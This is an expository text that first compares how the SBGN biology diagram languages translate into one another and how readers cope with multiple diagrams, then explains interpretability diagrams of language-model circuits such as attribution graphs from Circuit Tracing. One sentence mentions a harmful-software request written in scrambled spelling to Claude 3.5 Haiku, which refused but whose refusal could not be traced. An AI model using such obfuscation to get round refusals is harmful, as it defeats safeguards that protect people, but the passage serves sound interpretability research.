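Some of these arcs need careful reading. The isomerase can't raise both G6P and F6P at the same time, because it makes each from the other. Hexokinase supplies the isomerase with material but doesn't change the enzyme itself, so an arc between the two enzymes makes sense only if "activity" means how much material an enzyme processes, not how well it works.

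The combined map has an AND in place of each process, so it stays close to the original and saves little space. The other templates give simpler maps by leaving out either the enzymes' effects or the material.

### Losses and linked views

Every template removes the process nodes, and with them the record of which molecules take part in the same event. If the user merges the forms of a protein, the translation loses their states too. AF has no symbol for a multimer, several near-identical molecules bound together, so a pair of receptors looks the same as a single one. The translation also omits the number of molecules that a reaction uses.

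SBGN-ED partly makes up for this by showing the two maps side by side. If the reader selects a node or arc in one map, the program highlights the corresponding elements in the other. Selecting ERK's single activity in an AF map, for example, should highlight the PD pools it came from. One PD map can link to several AF maps at once, so a reader can compare the results of different templates.

The program also gives each AF node the same position, size and colour as in the PD map, and puts a merged node at the average position of the original nodes. Vogt and colleagues chose this over a tidier layout so that readers who know the PD map can find their way around the AF map.

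### Finding inhibition without an inhibition arc

These rules translate the founders' map of ERK poorly. The map shows the drug U0126 binding MEK, with no inhibition arc. The enzyme activities template uses only modulation arcs, so it would leave U0126 unconnected. The combined template would show U0126 AND MEK leading to their complex. Neither result shows that the drug lowers MEK's activity, which is the main thing a reader would want to learn from the AF map.

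SBGN Bricks' *PD2AF Converter* describes a later program, PD2AF, that looks for patterns like this. It builds on the rules of Vogt and colleagues but is meant to produce a map closer to an AF map drawn by hand, with as few complexes as possible. It removes complexes that are only intermediate steps. If a molecule keeps an active protein from acting by binding it in a complex, the program can replace the complex with a negative influence.

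PD2AF also detects inhibition through a competing process. Suppose an inactive protein can change into either an active form or a second inactive form. Anything that speeds up the change into the second inactive form leaves less protein to become active, so it acts as an inhibitor even though its arc in the PD map is a stimulation.

To find such patterns, the program has to know which forms are active. It treats phosphorylation as activation if two conditions hold:

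- The unphosphorylated form has no outgoing regulatory arcs, so it doesn't affect any other process.
- The phosphorylated form has outgoing regulatory arcs, or could have some that the map doesn't show.

If both forms have outgoing arcs, the AF map may need two activities for the same protein. SBGN Bricks gives the example of PFK, an enzyme with two functions, which another enzyme phosphorylates.

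The conditions are sensible, but how well they work depends on how complete the PD map is. If the map omits something that the unphosphorylated form does, PD2AF will wrongly treat that form as inactive. The words "could have" also leave much to interpretation. In the founders' map, none of the four forms of ERK acts on anything, so a biologist has to specify that ERK with both phosphates is the active form.

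### The mathematics of influence

There is also a more general way to find hidden inhibition without a list of patterns. In *Computational Methods in Systems and Synthetic Biology*, Fages sets out a theorem that he and Sylvain Soliman published in 2008. It gives conditions under which the reactions alone determine which molecules raise or lower which others, whatever the exact reaction rates.

Suppose reaction i uses lᵢ(B) molecules of B and makes rᵢ(B), and happens at rate eᵢ. A catalyst counts on both sides, because the reaction needs it and gives it back. The amount of B, written x_B, then changes at the rate

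dx_B/dt = Σᵢ (rᵢ(B) − lᵢ(B)) · eᵢ

There are two ways to define the influence of A on B:

- **From the equations:** A has a positive influence on B if adding a little A increases dx_B/dt for at least some amounts of the molecules, and a negative influence if it decreases dx_B/dt for at least some amounts.
- **From the reactions:** A has a positive influence on B if some reaction needs A and makes more B than it uses, and a negative influence if some reaction needs A and uses more B than it makes.

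The definition based on reactions is much easier to apply, because it requires no rates. The theorem proves that both definitions give the same graph if two conditions hold:

1. Adding more of a molecule never slows a reaction, and each reaction speeds up, for at least some amounts, with exactly the molecules it needs.
2. No molecule has both a positive and a negative influence on the same target.

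Several common rate laws satisfy condition 1. The simplest is mass action, in which the rate is proportional to the amounts of the reactants multiplied together.

The proof is based on the sign of each reaction's contribution to A's influence on B. By condition 1, adding A can only speed a reaction up, so the contribution is positive if the reaction makes B and negative if it uses B up. If all the contributions have the same sign, they can't cancel out. If some are positive and some negative, the overall sign depends on their sizes, and therefore on the rates.

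Here is the theorem applied to ERK, with just two reactions and with only one phosphorylation site:

- U0126 + MEK → complex, at rate k₁·U·M
- ERK + MEK → phosphorylated ERK + MEK, at rate k₂·M·E

U, M and E are the amounts of free U0126, free MEK and unphosphorylated ERK, and P is the amount of phosphorylated ERK. This gives:

- dM/dt = −k₁·U·M
- dP/dt = k₂·M·E

The equation for M has no term for MEK's catalysis, because the reaction returns each MEK molecule it uses. Each added unit of U0126 changes dM/dt by −k₁·M, which is negative, so U0126 inhibits MEK. Each added unit of MEK changes dP/dt by k₂·E, which is positive, so MEK raises phosphorylated ERK. These two influences form the AF map that the founders drew by hand, and they hold for any positive k₁ and k₂.

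But the whole graph has five nodes and ten arcs, so it isn't yet a good AF map. It includes a negative influence from MEK to U0126, because MEK uses up the free drug, and another from MEK to unphosphorylated ERK. Three of the arcs are negative influences of a molecule on itself.

A person also has to choose which form of ERK counts as active. Merging the two forms into one node would give MEK both a positive and a negative influence on ERK, which would break condition 2.

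The theorem helps with the choices in the table of arcs. Vogt and colleagues suggest "unknown or negative" for a catalyst's influence on what a reaction uses up. The theorem supports "negative", as long as no other reaction has the opposite effect. In a reversible reaction like the isomerase's, the enzyme can raise either metabolite and lower the other, depending on how much of each there is, so "unknown" would be more accurate than the template's two positive influences.

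Fages also gives an example with two reactions where the graphs differ. A breaks down at rate k₁·A in one reaction and stimulates its own production at rate k₂·A in the other. In the graph from the reactions, A has both a positive and a negative influence on itself. But the equation is dA/dt = (k₂ − k₁)·A, so the true influence has only one sign, or none if the two constants are equal. If condition 2 fails in this way, the graph from the reactions still contains every true influence, but it may also contain false ones.

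Whether condition 2 holds probably depends on the map. It holds for a model with 500 variables and 800 reactions, based on Kohn's map of how mammalian cells control their division. A computer took 0.2 seconds to find the model's 1,231 positive and 1,089 negative influences. Condition 2 fails for a much smaller model of cell division, in which a protein complex called MPF activates more of itself but can also turn back into its inactive form. More detail can remove such a conflict between signs, as Kohn's map does by showing that MPF acts on itself through other proteins.

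An ordinary PD inhibition arc breaks condition 1, because adding the inhibitor slows the reaction. Fages and Soliman extended the theorem to cover such arcs by listing each reaction's inhibitors separately. An inhibitor then has a negative influence on what the reaction makes and a positive one on what it uses up.

### Influences nobody drew

The mathematical approach can also find influences that a hand-drawn AF map would leave out. The MAP kinase cascade runs in one direction, so its AF map usually has no feedback loop. But the graph that Fages derives from the reactions contains negative feedback. Because the kinases bind each other, a kinase can tie up the one before it, which is again inhibition by sequestration.

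This feedback is important because a system of this kind can't keep oscillating without a negative feedback loop. Researchers have found sustained oscillations in a mathematical model of the cascade, which would puzzle someone who had only the usual AF map.

However, some of the extra loops are uninformative. Whenever two molecules bind, each reduces the free amount of the other, and these two negative influences form a loop that reinforces change. A system needs such a loop to have more than one steady state, but if every binding reaction creates one, a modeller learns very little from finding one.

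*Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (Baudier, Fages and Soliman, 2018) deals with this by labelling each influence with the reaction it came from. The method can then ignore any loop that uses the same reaction twice, along with some other uninformative loops. In the paper, such tests ruled out multiple steady states in 160 of 506 published models. Similar labels could also show readers of an AF map where each arc came from when they don't have the PD map open.

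### From a map to a model that runs

Vogt and colleagues warn against mistaking an SBGN map, which is a picture of knowledge, for a mathematical model that people can run. The program CaSQ, described by Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues (2020) in *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ*, turns detailed maps into Boolean (on/off) models rather than into other maps. CaSQ first read maps from the drawing program CellDesigner, and according to *TabularQual* it now also reads PD maps in SBGN's own file format.

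CaSQ works in four steps:

1. It shrinks the map, for instance by deleting an inactive form whose only role is to turn into another form of the same protein.
2. It draws a positive influence from each reactant and catalyst to each product, and a negative one from each inhibitor.
3. It gives each node a rule. A node is on if at least one reaction that makes it is on. A reaction is on if all its reactants are on, all its inhibitors are off and at least one of its catalysts is on.
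4. It can remove parts that aren't connected to the rest, and makes the names of the remaining nodes more precise.

The rules specify how influences combine, which an AF map's arrows don't show. *Synthesis of Boolean Networks from Biological Dynamical Constraints using Answer-Set Programming* (2019) notes that different Boolean models can have the same graph of influences. For example, if A and B both activate C, then C might need both of them or just one. CaSQ writes its rules on the assumption that one catalyst is enough, because biologists rarely know that a target needs two.

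Aghamiri and colleagues tried CaSQ on five maps with 125 to 1,361 nodes each. CaSQ took at most about five seconds per map and reduced the number of nodes by 14% to 45%. For two of the maps, they could compare the result with a model that other researchers had built by hand.

One of these was about mast cells, a type of immune cell. CaSQ's model correctly predicted the effects of removing either of two proteins. The researchers also compared its stable states, the combinations of on and off that stop changing, with those of the hand-built model. Across the 30 components the models shared, the hand-built model had nine stable states. CaSQ's model matched three of them exactly, four with one component different, and two with two different. But it had 43,392 stable states across those components, so it allows many that the hand-built model rules out.

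The other comparison, for the MAP kinase network, was less successful. Of six known behaviours, CaSQ's model reproduced three fully and two partly. In two of the three successes, the model lacked a component that the test was supposed to change. In the sixth case, permanently active RAF or RAS should have switched ERK on, but ERK stayed off. Aghamiri and colleagues call the rules preliminary and expect modellers to adjust them.

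These results suggest that CaSQ can give researchers a useful start on a model, but that they still need to develop it further. Researchers use it this way. For example, *Large-scale computational modelling of the M1 and M2 synovial macrophages* describes using CaSQ to turn maps of immune cells in rheumatoid arthritis into Boolean models.

CaSQ and PD2AF handle hidden inhibition differently. CaSQ's model includes an inhibition only if the map has an inhibition arc. Aghamiri and colleagues object that PD2AF deletes the products of some reactions, even though an inactive product can be a meaningful result of a map. They also deliberately ignore the mutual inhibition between reactants that the mathematics predicts.

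Because of this choice, the drug U0126 would have no effect in a simulation of the founders' map of ERK. Under CaSQ's rules, switching on U0126 would switch on its complex with MEK, but MEK itself would stay on and keep phosphorylating ERK. An author who plans to use CaSQ should therefore draw the inhibition with a bar, even though the PD map then shows less of the mechanism.

### Expanding an ER map into PD

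Vogt and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to translations between the other languages. In principle, a computer could translate ER into PD by starting with the molecules in the map and applying every rule to them. Each new form would become a pool and each change a process, and the computer would keep applying the rules until nothing new appeared. Software for rule-based modelling already expands its own rules this way.

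ERK with two independent sites would expand into four forms and four phosphorylation steps. The receptor map by Sorokin and colleagues would expand into 153 pools. Some expansions would never finish. For example, a protein that can bind copies of itself at both ends can form chains of any length, and each length needs its own pool.

The computer would also have to fill some gaps. ER assumes that every change is reversible, so a rule for adding a phosphate implies that something can remove it, but the map may not include the enzyme that removes it. Missing arcs are a bigger problem. If an ER map has no arc between ERK's two sites, the PD version will include a step in which MEK phosphorylates the threonine first, but whoever drew the map may not have known whether the order mattered.

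Translating a PD map into an ER map means finding processes that make the same change in different circumstances, such as the two in which MEK phosphorylates the tyrosine, and merging them into one rule. But PD maps don't include rates. MEK might phosphorylate the tyrosine ten times faster when the threonine already has a phosphate, and the ER map would then wrongly treat the two sites as independent.

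The rule-based language rxncon suggests that a language like ER can be a good starting point for a Boolean model. Aghamiri and colleagues note that users already write the conditions in rxncon, so a program doesn't have to infer them from the shape of a map, as CaSQ does.

### Levels or projections?

Vogt and colleagues say that translation is possible because the three languages are levels of abstraction. Aghamiri and colleagues also rank the languages, calling PD the most detailed, and the sbgnbricks wiki describes AF as a simplification of PD with the least detail. SBGN's founders instead called the languages projections, and the SBGN website adds that they are "orthogonal and complementary". Balci and colleagues combine these descriptions, calling the languages views of a biological process with varying levels of detail.

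PD and AF are close to being levels, because most of an AF map can be derived from the PD map. The PD map can't be recovered from the AF map, because many different PD maps lead to the same AF map. For example, any of the five mechanisms by which U0126 could inhibit MEK would give the same bar from U0126 to MEK.

Ordinary AF maps don't have numbers on their arcs, and adding them wouldn't fully solve this problem. *Influence Networks compared with Reaction Networks* shows that influence networks with numerical strengths can express the same differential equations as reaction networks, but are less expressive for models based on molecule counts or on things switching on and off in separate steps.

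An AF map can also show which form is active when the PD map doesn't, but an author can remove this difference by marking the active forms in the PD map.

ER doesn't fit between PD and AF in level of detail. A middle level should contain less than PD, but the receptor's few ER rules are enough to produce all 153 pools, which an AF map of the receptor couldn't do. ER is shorter than PD mainly because it avoids repetition, and only partly because it leaves out details such as how many ions a pump moves. ER can also show that a drug weakens one particular effect of a protein, which PD can't.

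The word "orthogonal" overstates the difference between the languages if it means that they are independent. Fages and Soliman's theorem shows that, under fairly broad conditions, the reactions determine the sign of every influence. An AF map could therefore contradict a PD map of the same system if the two were drawn separately.

The three languages are probably best described as two levels, with PD and ER side by side on the lower one and AF above them. SBGN's founders similarly divide the languages into mechanistic and conceptual. *Synthesis of Boolean networks from the structure and dynamics of reaction networks* (Vaginay, 2023) makes a similar distinction between biological models based on mechanisms, which list reactions, and those based on influences, which give the effect of each component on the others. ER doesn't fit neatly into either of these groups, because it uses influences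 to describe mechanisms.

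## Are all three languages used, and do several diagrams help readers?

Biologists use Process Description (PD) the most, Activity Flow (AF) less and Entity Relationship (ER) hardly at all. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on how well people read the three languages. The closest evidence on whether several diagrams help readers comes from business and software design.

### Tools and maps

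In 2009, *Launch of the first standard graphical notation for biology* predicted that biologists would adopt SBGN quickly and widely, partly because it had three simple types of diagram. SBGN's website lists software and databases by the languages they support, and another page collects SBGN maps from publications as examples. Counting the entries, with the software list as it stood in April 2024, gives these totals:

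| | Listed | PD | AF | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Converters and viewers | 11 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling programs and map servers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Databases | 17 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Older tools | 15 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Example maps | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All 25 current tools support PD, six support AF, and four support ER. These numbers don't measure how much each language is used, because a program with thousands of users counts the same as one with ten. According to the website, its list of tools may also be incomplete.

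The AF numbers are probably too low. The list shows only PD for the drawing program CellDesigner, but *A guide for developing comprehensive systems biology maps of disease mechanisms* (Mazein, Acencio and colleagues, 2023) explains that the program has a second palette for AF-style diagrams. The guide also describes a map of Parkinson's disease as using both PD and AF, while the website shows only PD for that map.

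Support for ER has barely changed in over a decade. A table from around 2012 on the sbgnbricks wiki lists seven drawing tools, of which only SBGN-ED and the Edinburgh Pathway Editor (active until 2011) support ER. The newer list also has seven editors, of which only SBGN-ED and PathVisio support ER. The website's only example of an ER map shows how calmodulin regulates the enzyme CaMKII, which is also the subject of the main example in the ER specification.

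The clearest statement about which SBGN languages are used comes from people who make disease maps, which are large diagrams, or sets of diagrams, of what goes wrong in a disease. Mazein and colleagues call PD and AF the two most used SBGN languages and report that makers of disease maps don't currently use ER. Of the nine maps they give as examples of different designs, eight use PD, four use AF and none uses ER.

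Disease maps are only one use of SBGN, and biologists may draw ER maps for other purposes. But ER is probably not popular elsewhere, since none of the 17 databases on SBGN's list supports it.

### Revisions since 2015

The dates of the specifications seem at first to fit this pattern. According to SBGN's list, new versions of all three languages came out on the same day in September 2015, and the only later version listed is PD's from 2019. Balci and colleagues updated PD again in 2026, but ER and AF don't seem to have newer versions.

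But AF has gone just as long as ER without a revision, and people do use AF. A language may go unrevised because nobody is interested in it or because its users are happy with it. The revision dates show where the editors have put their effort, which is only weak evidence of how much biologists use each language.

### Why do so few people use ER?

SBGN's editors don't seem to have published an explanation, though they acknowledge some of ER's weaknesses, such as being harder to read than PD. The sbgnbricks wiki recommends ER only for networks of proteins that interact with each other, a narrower use than it gives for PD. None of this shows that biologists considered ER and rejected it for these reasons.

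A lack of software may be one reason ER is rarely used. Makers of disease maps often draw in CellDesigner, which doesn't support ER. However, SBGN-ED has supported it since around 2012, so a biologist who wanted to draw an ER map could have. The shortage of tools might also result from low demand.

There is also little ready-made material for an ER map. Mazein and colleagues list databases that can be reused for layers of a disease map, such as Reactome for the reactions in a PD layer and SIGNOR for the influences in an AF layer. They list nothing equivalent for ER, so an author might have to write most of the rules from scratch.

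The people who would gain most from ER may not need a diagram. They face a combinatorial explosion and often want to simulate the system too. Languages like BioNetGen let them write rules that a computer can run, and an ER map would then be extra work.

All of this is conjecture. A survey that asked biologists why they chose one language over another would help to settle it.

### What nobody has tested

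SBGN's founders based their design principles on their own experience developing notations and software, not on tests with readers. Later research has added little evidence from readers. Gostner, Baldacci and colleagues (2014), in *Graphical Modelling Tools for Systems Biology*, surveyed biologists online about how usable various graphical modelling languages were. But their study was about modelling reaction pathways, which is what PD is for, and a survey of opinions can't show how often people misread a diagram.

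Researchers have run suitable experiments on other notations. *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* describes how Gross and Doerr compared two notations for business processes, one of them from the Unified Modeling Language (UML). In one experiment, students had 60 minutes to draw diagrams by hand, and the researchers counted the elements and errors. In another, people new to both notations answered 14 questions about finished diagrams and then looked for mistakes in faulty ones.

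Someone could do the same with PD, ER and AF maps of ERK, but the results would be hard to interpret because the three maps leave out different things on purpose. A reader with only the AF map can't say how many phosphates ERK carries, however clear the map is. It would be more useful to give everyone the same questions and vary which maps they get: one alone, two separate maps, or two linked maps.

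### Eleven diagrams of one business

Kim and Hahn's (1997) experiment in *Reasoning with Multiple Diagrams* comes close to the last part of that design. They gave students a set of diagrams of a real business and asked them to find what was wrong with the business. Experts had already identified two fundamental problems, so there was a correct answer.

The students were seniors at Yonsei University in Seoul who had just spent a semester learning to use such diagrams. Nine got 11 diagrams drawn in the standard way. Another eight got a modified set, but Kim and Hahn dropped one student because the recording of his reasoning was poor, leaving seven.

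For the modified set, Kim and Hahn redrew the diagrams of messages between parts of the business, which had shown the parts as vertical lines, to look like the diagram of the business's structure. They also added an overview of all the business's processes. The modified set had 14 diagrams but contained the same information as the original. To check this, they translated both sets back into ordinary language and revised the diagrams until the descriptions matched.

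Each student had 90 minutes and thought aloud while working. The last five rows of the table are averages per student:

| | Standard set (9 students) | Modified set (7 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found both problems | 2 | 6 |
| Students who found one problem | 3 | 1 |
| Students who found neither | 4 | 0 |
| Switches between diagrams | 99 | 346 |
| Round trips to another diagram and back | 26 | 136 |
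| Hypotheses about the business | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Refinements of those hypotheses | 10.7 | 40.6 |
| Diagrams used per hypothesis | 1.8 | 4.7 |

Four of the nine students with the standard set found nothing, even though they had practised with every kind of diagram in it. So someone who can read each diagram may still not understand the whole system.

Kim and Hahn compare using several diagrams to looking through a keyhole, because the reader sees only a small part of the system at a time. The reader has to remember where to look next, pick out the relevant information from several diagrams, and merge it into one picture. The students with the modified set did more of this work, switching diagrams nearly four times a minute, compared with about once a minute in the other group. The changes probably made each switch easier and more likely to be useful.

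But the experiment was very small. Kim and Hahn report that the difference in problems found was statistically significant, with a probability below 5% of arising by chance. They used a chi-square test, which is unreliable for groups this small. An exact test on the same counts gives about 6%. The statistical evidence for differences in how students worked is much stronger, but how often they switched matters less than whether they got the right answer.

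The experiment also can't show whether the redrawn diagrams or the overview helped, because the same students got both. More importantly for SBGN, no group got a single large diagram, so the results don't show whether several diagrams are better than one. They do suggest that links between diagrams help people who already have several.

A later journal article on the same question, *How Do We Understand a System with (So) Many Diagrams?* (2000), also found that visual cues and information about the wider context helped people combine diagrams.

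### Splitting a diagram into parts

Some evidence suggests that splitting a large diagram helps readers. *Improving the Effectiveness of Visual Representations in Requirements Engineering* (Moody, Heymans and Matulevicius, 2009) cites experiments in which dividing diagrams into modules and levels improved users' understanding by more than 50%. Those diagrams showed what planned software should do.

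This result is more direct evidence for PD's submaps than for having three languages. A submap shows one part of the system in the same notation as the rest. PD, ER and AF maps can each cover the whole system, and the reader has to learn a new set of symbols for each language.

Psychologists call it split attention when people have to look back and forth between two sources to understand either. *Literal Encoding* (2020) cites studies in which people solved problems better when the instructions were inside the diagram, and performed tasks better when text and images were close together or linked. Two diagrams differ from a diagram and a text, but a reader moving between PD and AF maps also has to hold one in mind while searching the other.

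### Moody's requirement

Moody's theory of notation design, the Physics of Notations, takes both effects into account. It has nine principles, which Moody drew from theory and experiments in many fields. Three of them matter here, and *User Centered Development of Agent-based Business Process Models and Notations* (2014) summarizes them:

- **Complexity management:** a notation should have explicit ways of dealing with complexity, such as dividing a diagram into modules.
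- **Cognitive fit:** different tasks and audiences call for different versions of a notation.
- **Cognitive integration:** if there are several diagrams, the notation should have explicit ways of helping readers to combine them.

Cognitive fit is a good argument for having separate PD and AF maps, because a biochemist and a cancer researcher want to know different things. But the argument holds only if the maps also support cognitive integration. Readers must be able to find the matching element in another diagram easily, which is the perceptual side of integration, and see how the diagrams fit together, which is the conceptual side. Kim and Hahn's redrawn diagrams were meant to help with the perceptual side, and their overview with the conceptual side.

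The theory is better supported than one person's taste, but it isn't precise. Researchers who applied it to one type of UML diagram found it too vague to give objective results, and it doesn't specify how many links between diagrams are enough.

SBGN only partly meets the requirement. One PD map can link to another through submap handles, but the standard has no symbol for linking a PD map to an AF map, so software has to supply those links. SBGN-ED does this by highlighting matching elements.

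Authors can also help readers connect diagrams by making similar things look similar. *A visual analysis of the process of process modeling* (2015) recommends using the same colours, shades and shapes for the same things in different charts. Colour has no official meaning in SBGN, so an author can make ERK blue in all three maps. Shape is more difficult because the languages already fix it. Some shapes, such as the filled black circle, mean different things in PD and ER, so seeing them in both maps doesn't help readers connect the two.

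### Layers in practice

Makers of disease maps have reached a similar arrangement through experience. Mazein and colleagues recommend starting with a PD map and a simple overview, then adding an AF map, and eventually having several detailed maps under a single overview. The AsthmaMap has three connected layers:

| Layer | What it shows | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Interactions between cells | Similar to AF |
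| Middle | Influences between molecules | AF |
| Bottom | Biochemical reactions | PD |

The overview helps the people drawing the map talk to doctors and biologists, and it serves much the same purpose as Kim and Hahn's added diagram. Mazein and colleagues report no tests of whether readers understand a layered map better than a single one. With enough resources, they would build the layers anyway, because each layer also supports different kinds of modelling.

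Overall, the evidence suggests that splitting a system into several diagrams makes each one easier to read but adds the work of joining them. Whether this is worth it depends on how often a reader needs more than one. Someone who only wants to know whether the drug U0126 lowers ERK activity can use the AF map alone. Someone who wants to know which form of ERK becomes rarer needs both the AF and PD maps, and has to work out that "ERK" in the AF map means ERK with two phosphates. Labelling the AF node that way would save them this step.

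## What do present diagrams of neural network circuits show and hide?

Researchers draw the circuits inside neural networks in three main ways: as attribution graphs, as maps of weights and as supernode diagrams.

| Diagram | A node is | An edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A feature active at one point in one text | How much it contributed to a later feature in that text |
| Map of weights | A feature | How strongly it pushes another feature whenever it is active |
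| Supernode diagram | A group of features | The group's combined effect on another group in one text |

Most of these diagrams show language models, networks that predict how a text continues. A model starts from a text called the prompt, which it splits into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the model has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. A typical layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token.

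Vincent Abbott's *Neural Circuit Diagrams* presents a notation for this kind of structure, which engineers call the architecture. Despite the name, the diagrams don't show the circuits that a network learns. Engineers choose the architecture before training, so a model's diagram would look the same before training as after the model has learned to name the capital of Texas.

A diagram of a network's neurons and their connections does not clearly show what the network has learned, because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Most circuit diagrams therefore use features as nodes, and researchers have to extract these features first.

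### Building an attribution graph

The standard method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The first step is to train a "replacement model", in which features replace the MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalizes differences from the real MLPs' output and having many features active at once. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

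The replacement is a rough approximation of the original model. The research model's replacement had the same top prediction for the next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which left out easy tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence. The error in reconstructing the MLPs' output was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original can't explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement to fit a single prompt. They measure the difference between the real MLP output and the features' version of it, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also copy the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and some scaling factors from the original, and hold them fixed.

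The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error nodes make up any difference, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

With all this fixed, a feature's effect on the input of a later feature is just a multiplication:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t on this prompt)

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 3, the edge has a value of 6. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a reader can see where the input came from. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

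Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying the word's first letter in the right position, which lead to features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which is taken as given in the graph.

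### From millions of edges to a few dozen nodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, then A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

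B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if a feature supplies half of another feature's input, and that feature supplies 40% of the output's, the path between them has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, and the result explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

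They give these figures for a prompt about another made-up acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Error nodes and removed nodes both count as gaps.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

So even for a simple task, a graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves about 40% of this input unexplained.

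Other researchers can now make these graphs too. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for finding, viewing and testing circuits of features. People can also use the library without writing code through the website Neuronpedia, where Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

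### What an attribution graph can't show

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a slightly different prompt may give a graph with different nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Haiku seems to have many features for saying "during", each for certain contexts, so two graphs of what looks like the same behaviour may have few nodes in common.

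The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to show that these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

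Error nodes sometimes hide the source of a behavior. When a user asked Haiku for harmful software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

Diagrams can also hide steps when one feature can write to many layers, because that feature can replace a chain of similar features that pass a signal along. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with separate features for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one can't show.

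The edges describe the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ranking. In a broader test, they disturbed the original and the replacement in the same way. The two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly after that, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

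Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

A map of weights is the same for every prompt. Each feature responds to a particular pattern of numbers in the residual stream and adds a particular pattern to it. The "virtual weight" from one feature to another measures how well the pattern the first adds matches the pattern the second responds to. Multiplying this weight by the first feature's activation gives the part of an attribution edge that doesn't pass through attention heads.

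A model has millions of features, but its residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Suppose a model has to fit three unrelated features into two dimensions. The best it can do is point them 120° apart. Each feature then has a weight of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, even though they are unrelated.

Researchers call such accidental weights interference. Many have no effect in practice, because the two features are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest weights of a feature for saying the name of a game led to features with no clear connection to games. They also checked a sample of weights against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, many joined features that were never active together in that text.

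They propose two corrections, which both use how often features are active together. If V is the virtual weight, a_s the activation of the source and a_t that of the target, then:

- **Expected residual attribution (ERA):** V × the average of a_s, counting it as zero whenever the target is inactive
- **Target-weighted ERA (TWERA):** V × (average of a_s·a_t) ÷ (average of a_t)

Both are zero for features that are never active together, however large V is. With TWERA, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

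But the corrections can also mislead. Suppose V is only 0.1, but the source has an activation of 10 whenever the target is active. TWERA is then 1, and a tiny weight ends up near the top of the list because its features often occur together. The problem is worse for inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and both corrections delete the connection. For example, the suppression of "can't answer" features by familiar names could disappear this way.

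Another way to reduce interference is to look at a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining weights were easy to interpret. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 help activate features for answers ending in 5. The resulting map is limited to addition, but it covers all the sums at once, which no attribution graph can do.

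### How much of the map is interference?

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in tiny artificial networks where they knew which connections were useful. In one experiment, they fit 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. They think interference may be the main obstacle to maps that hold across prompts, and say they developed attribution graphs largely to avoid it.

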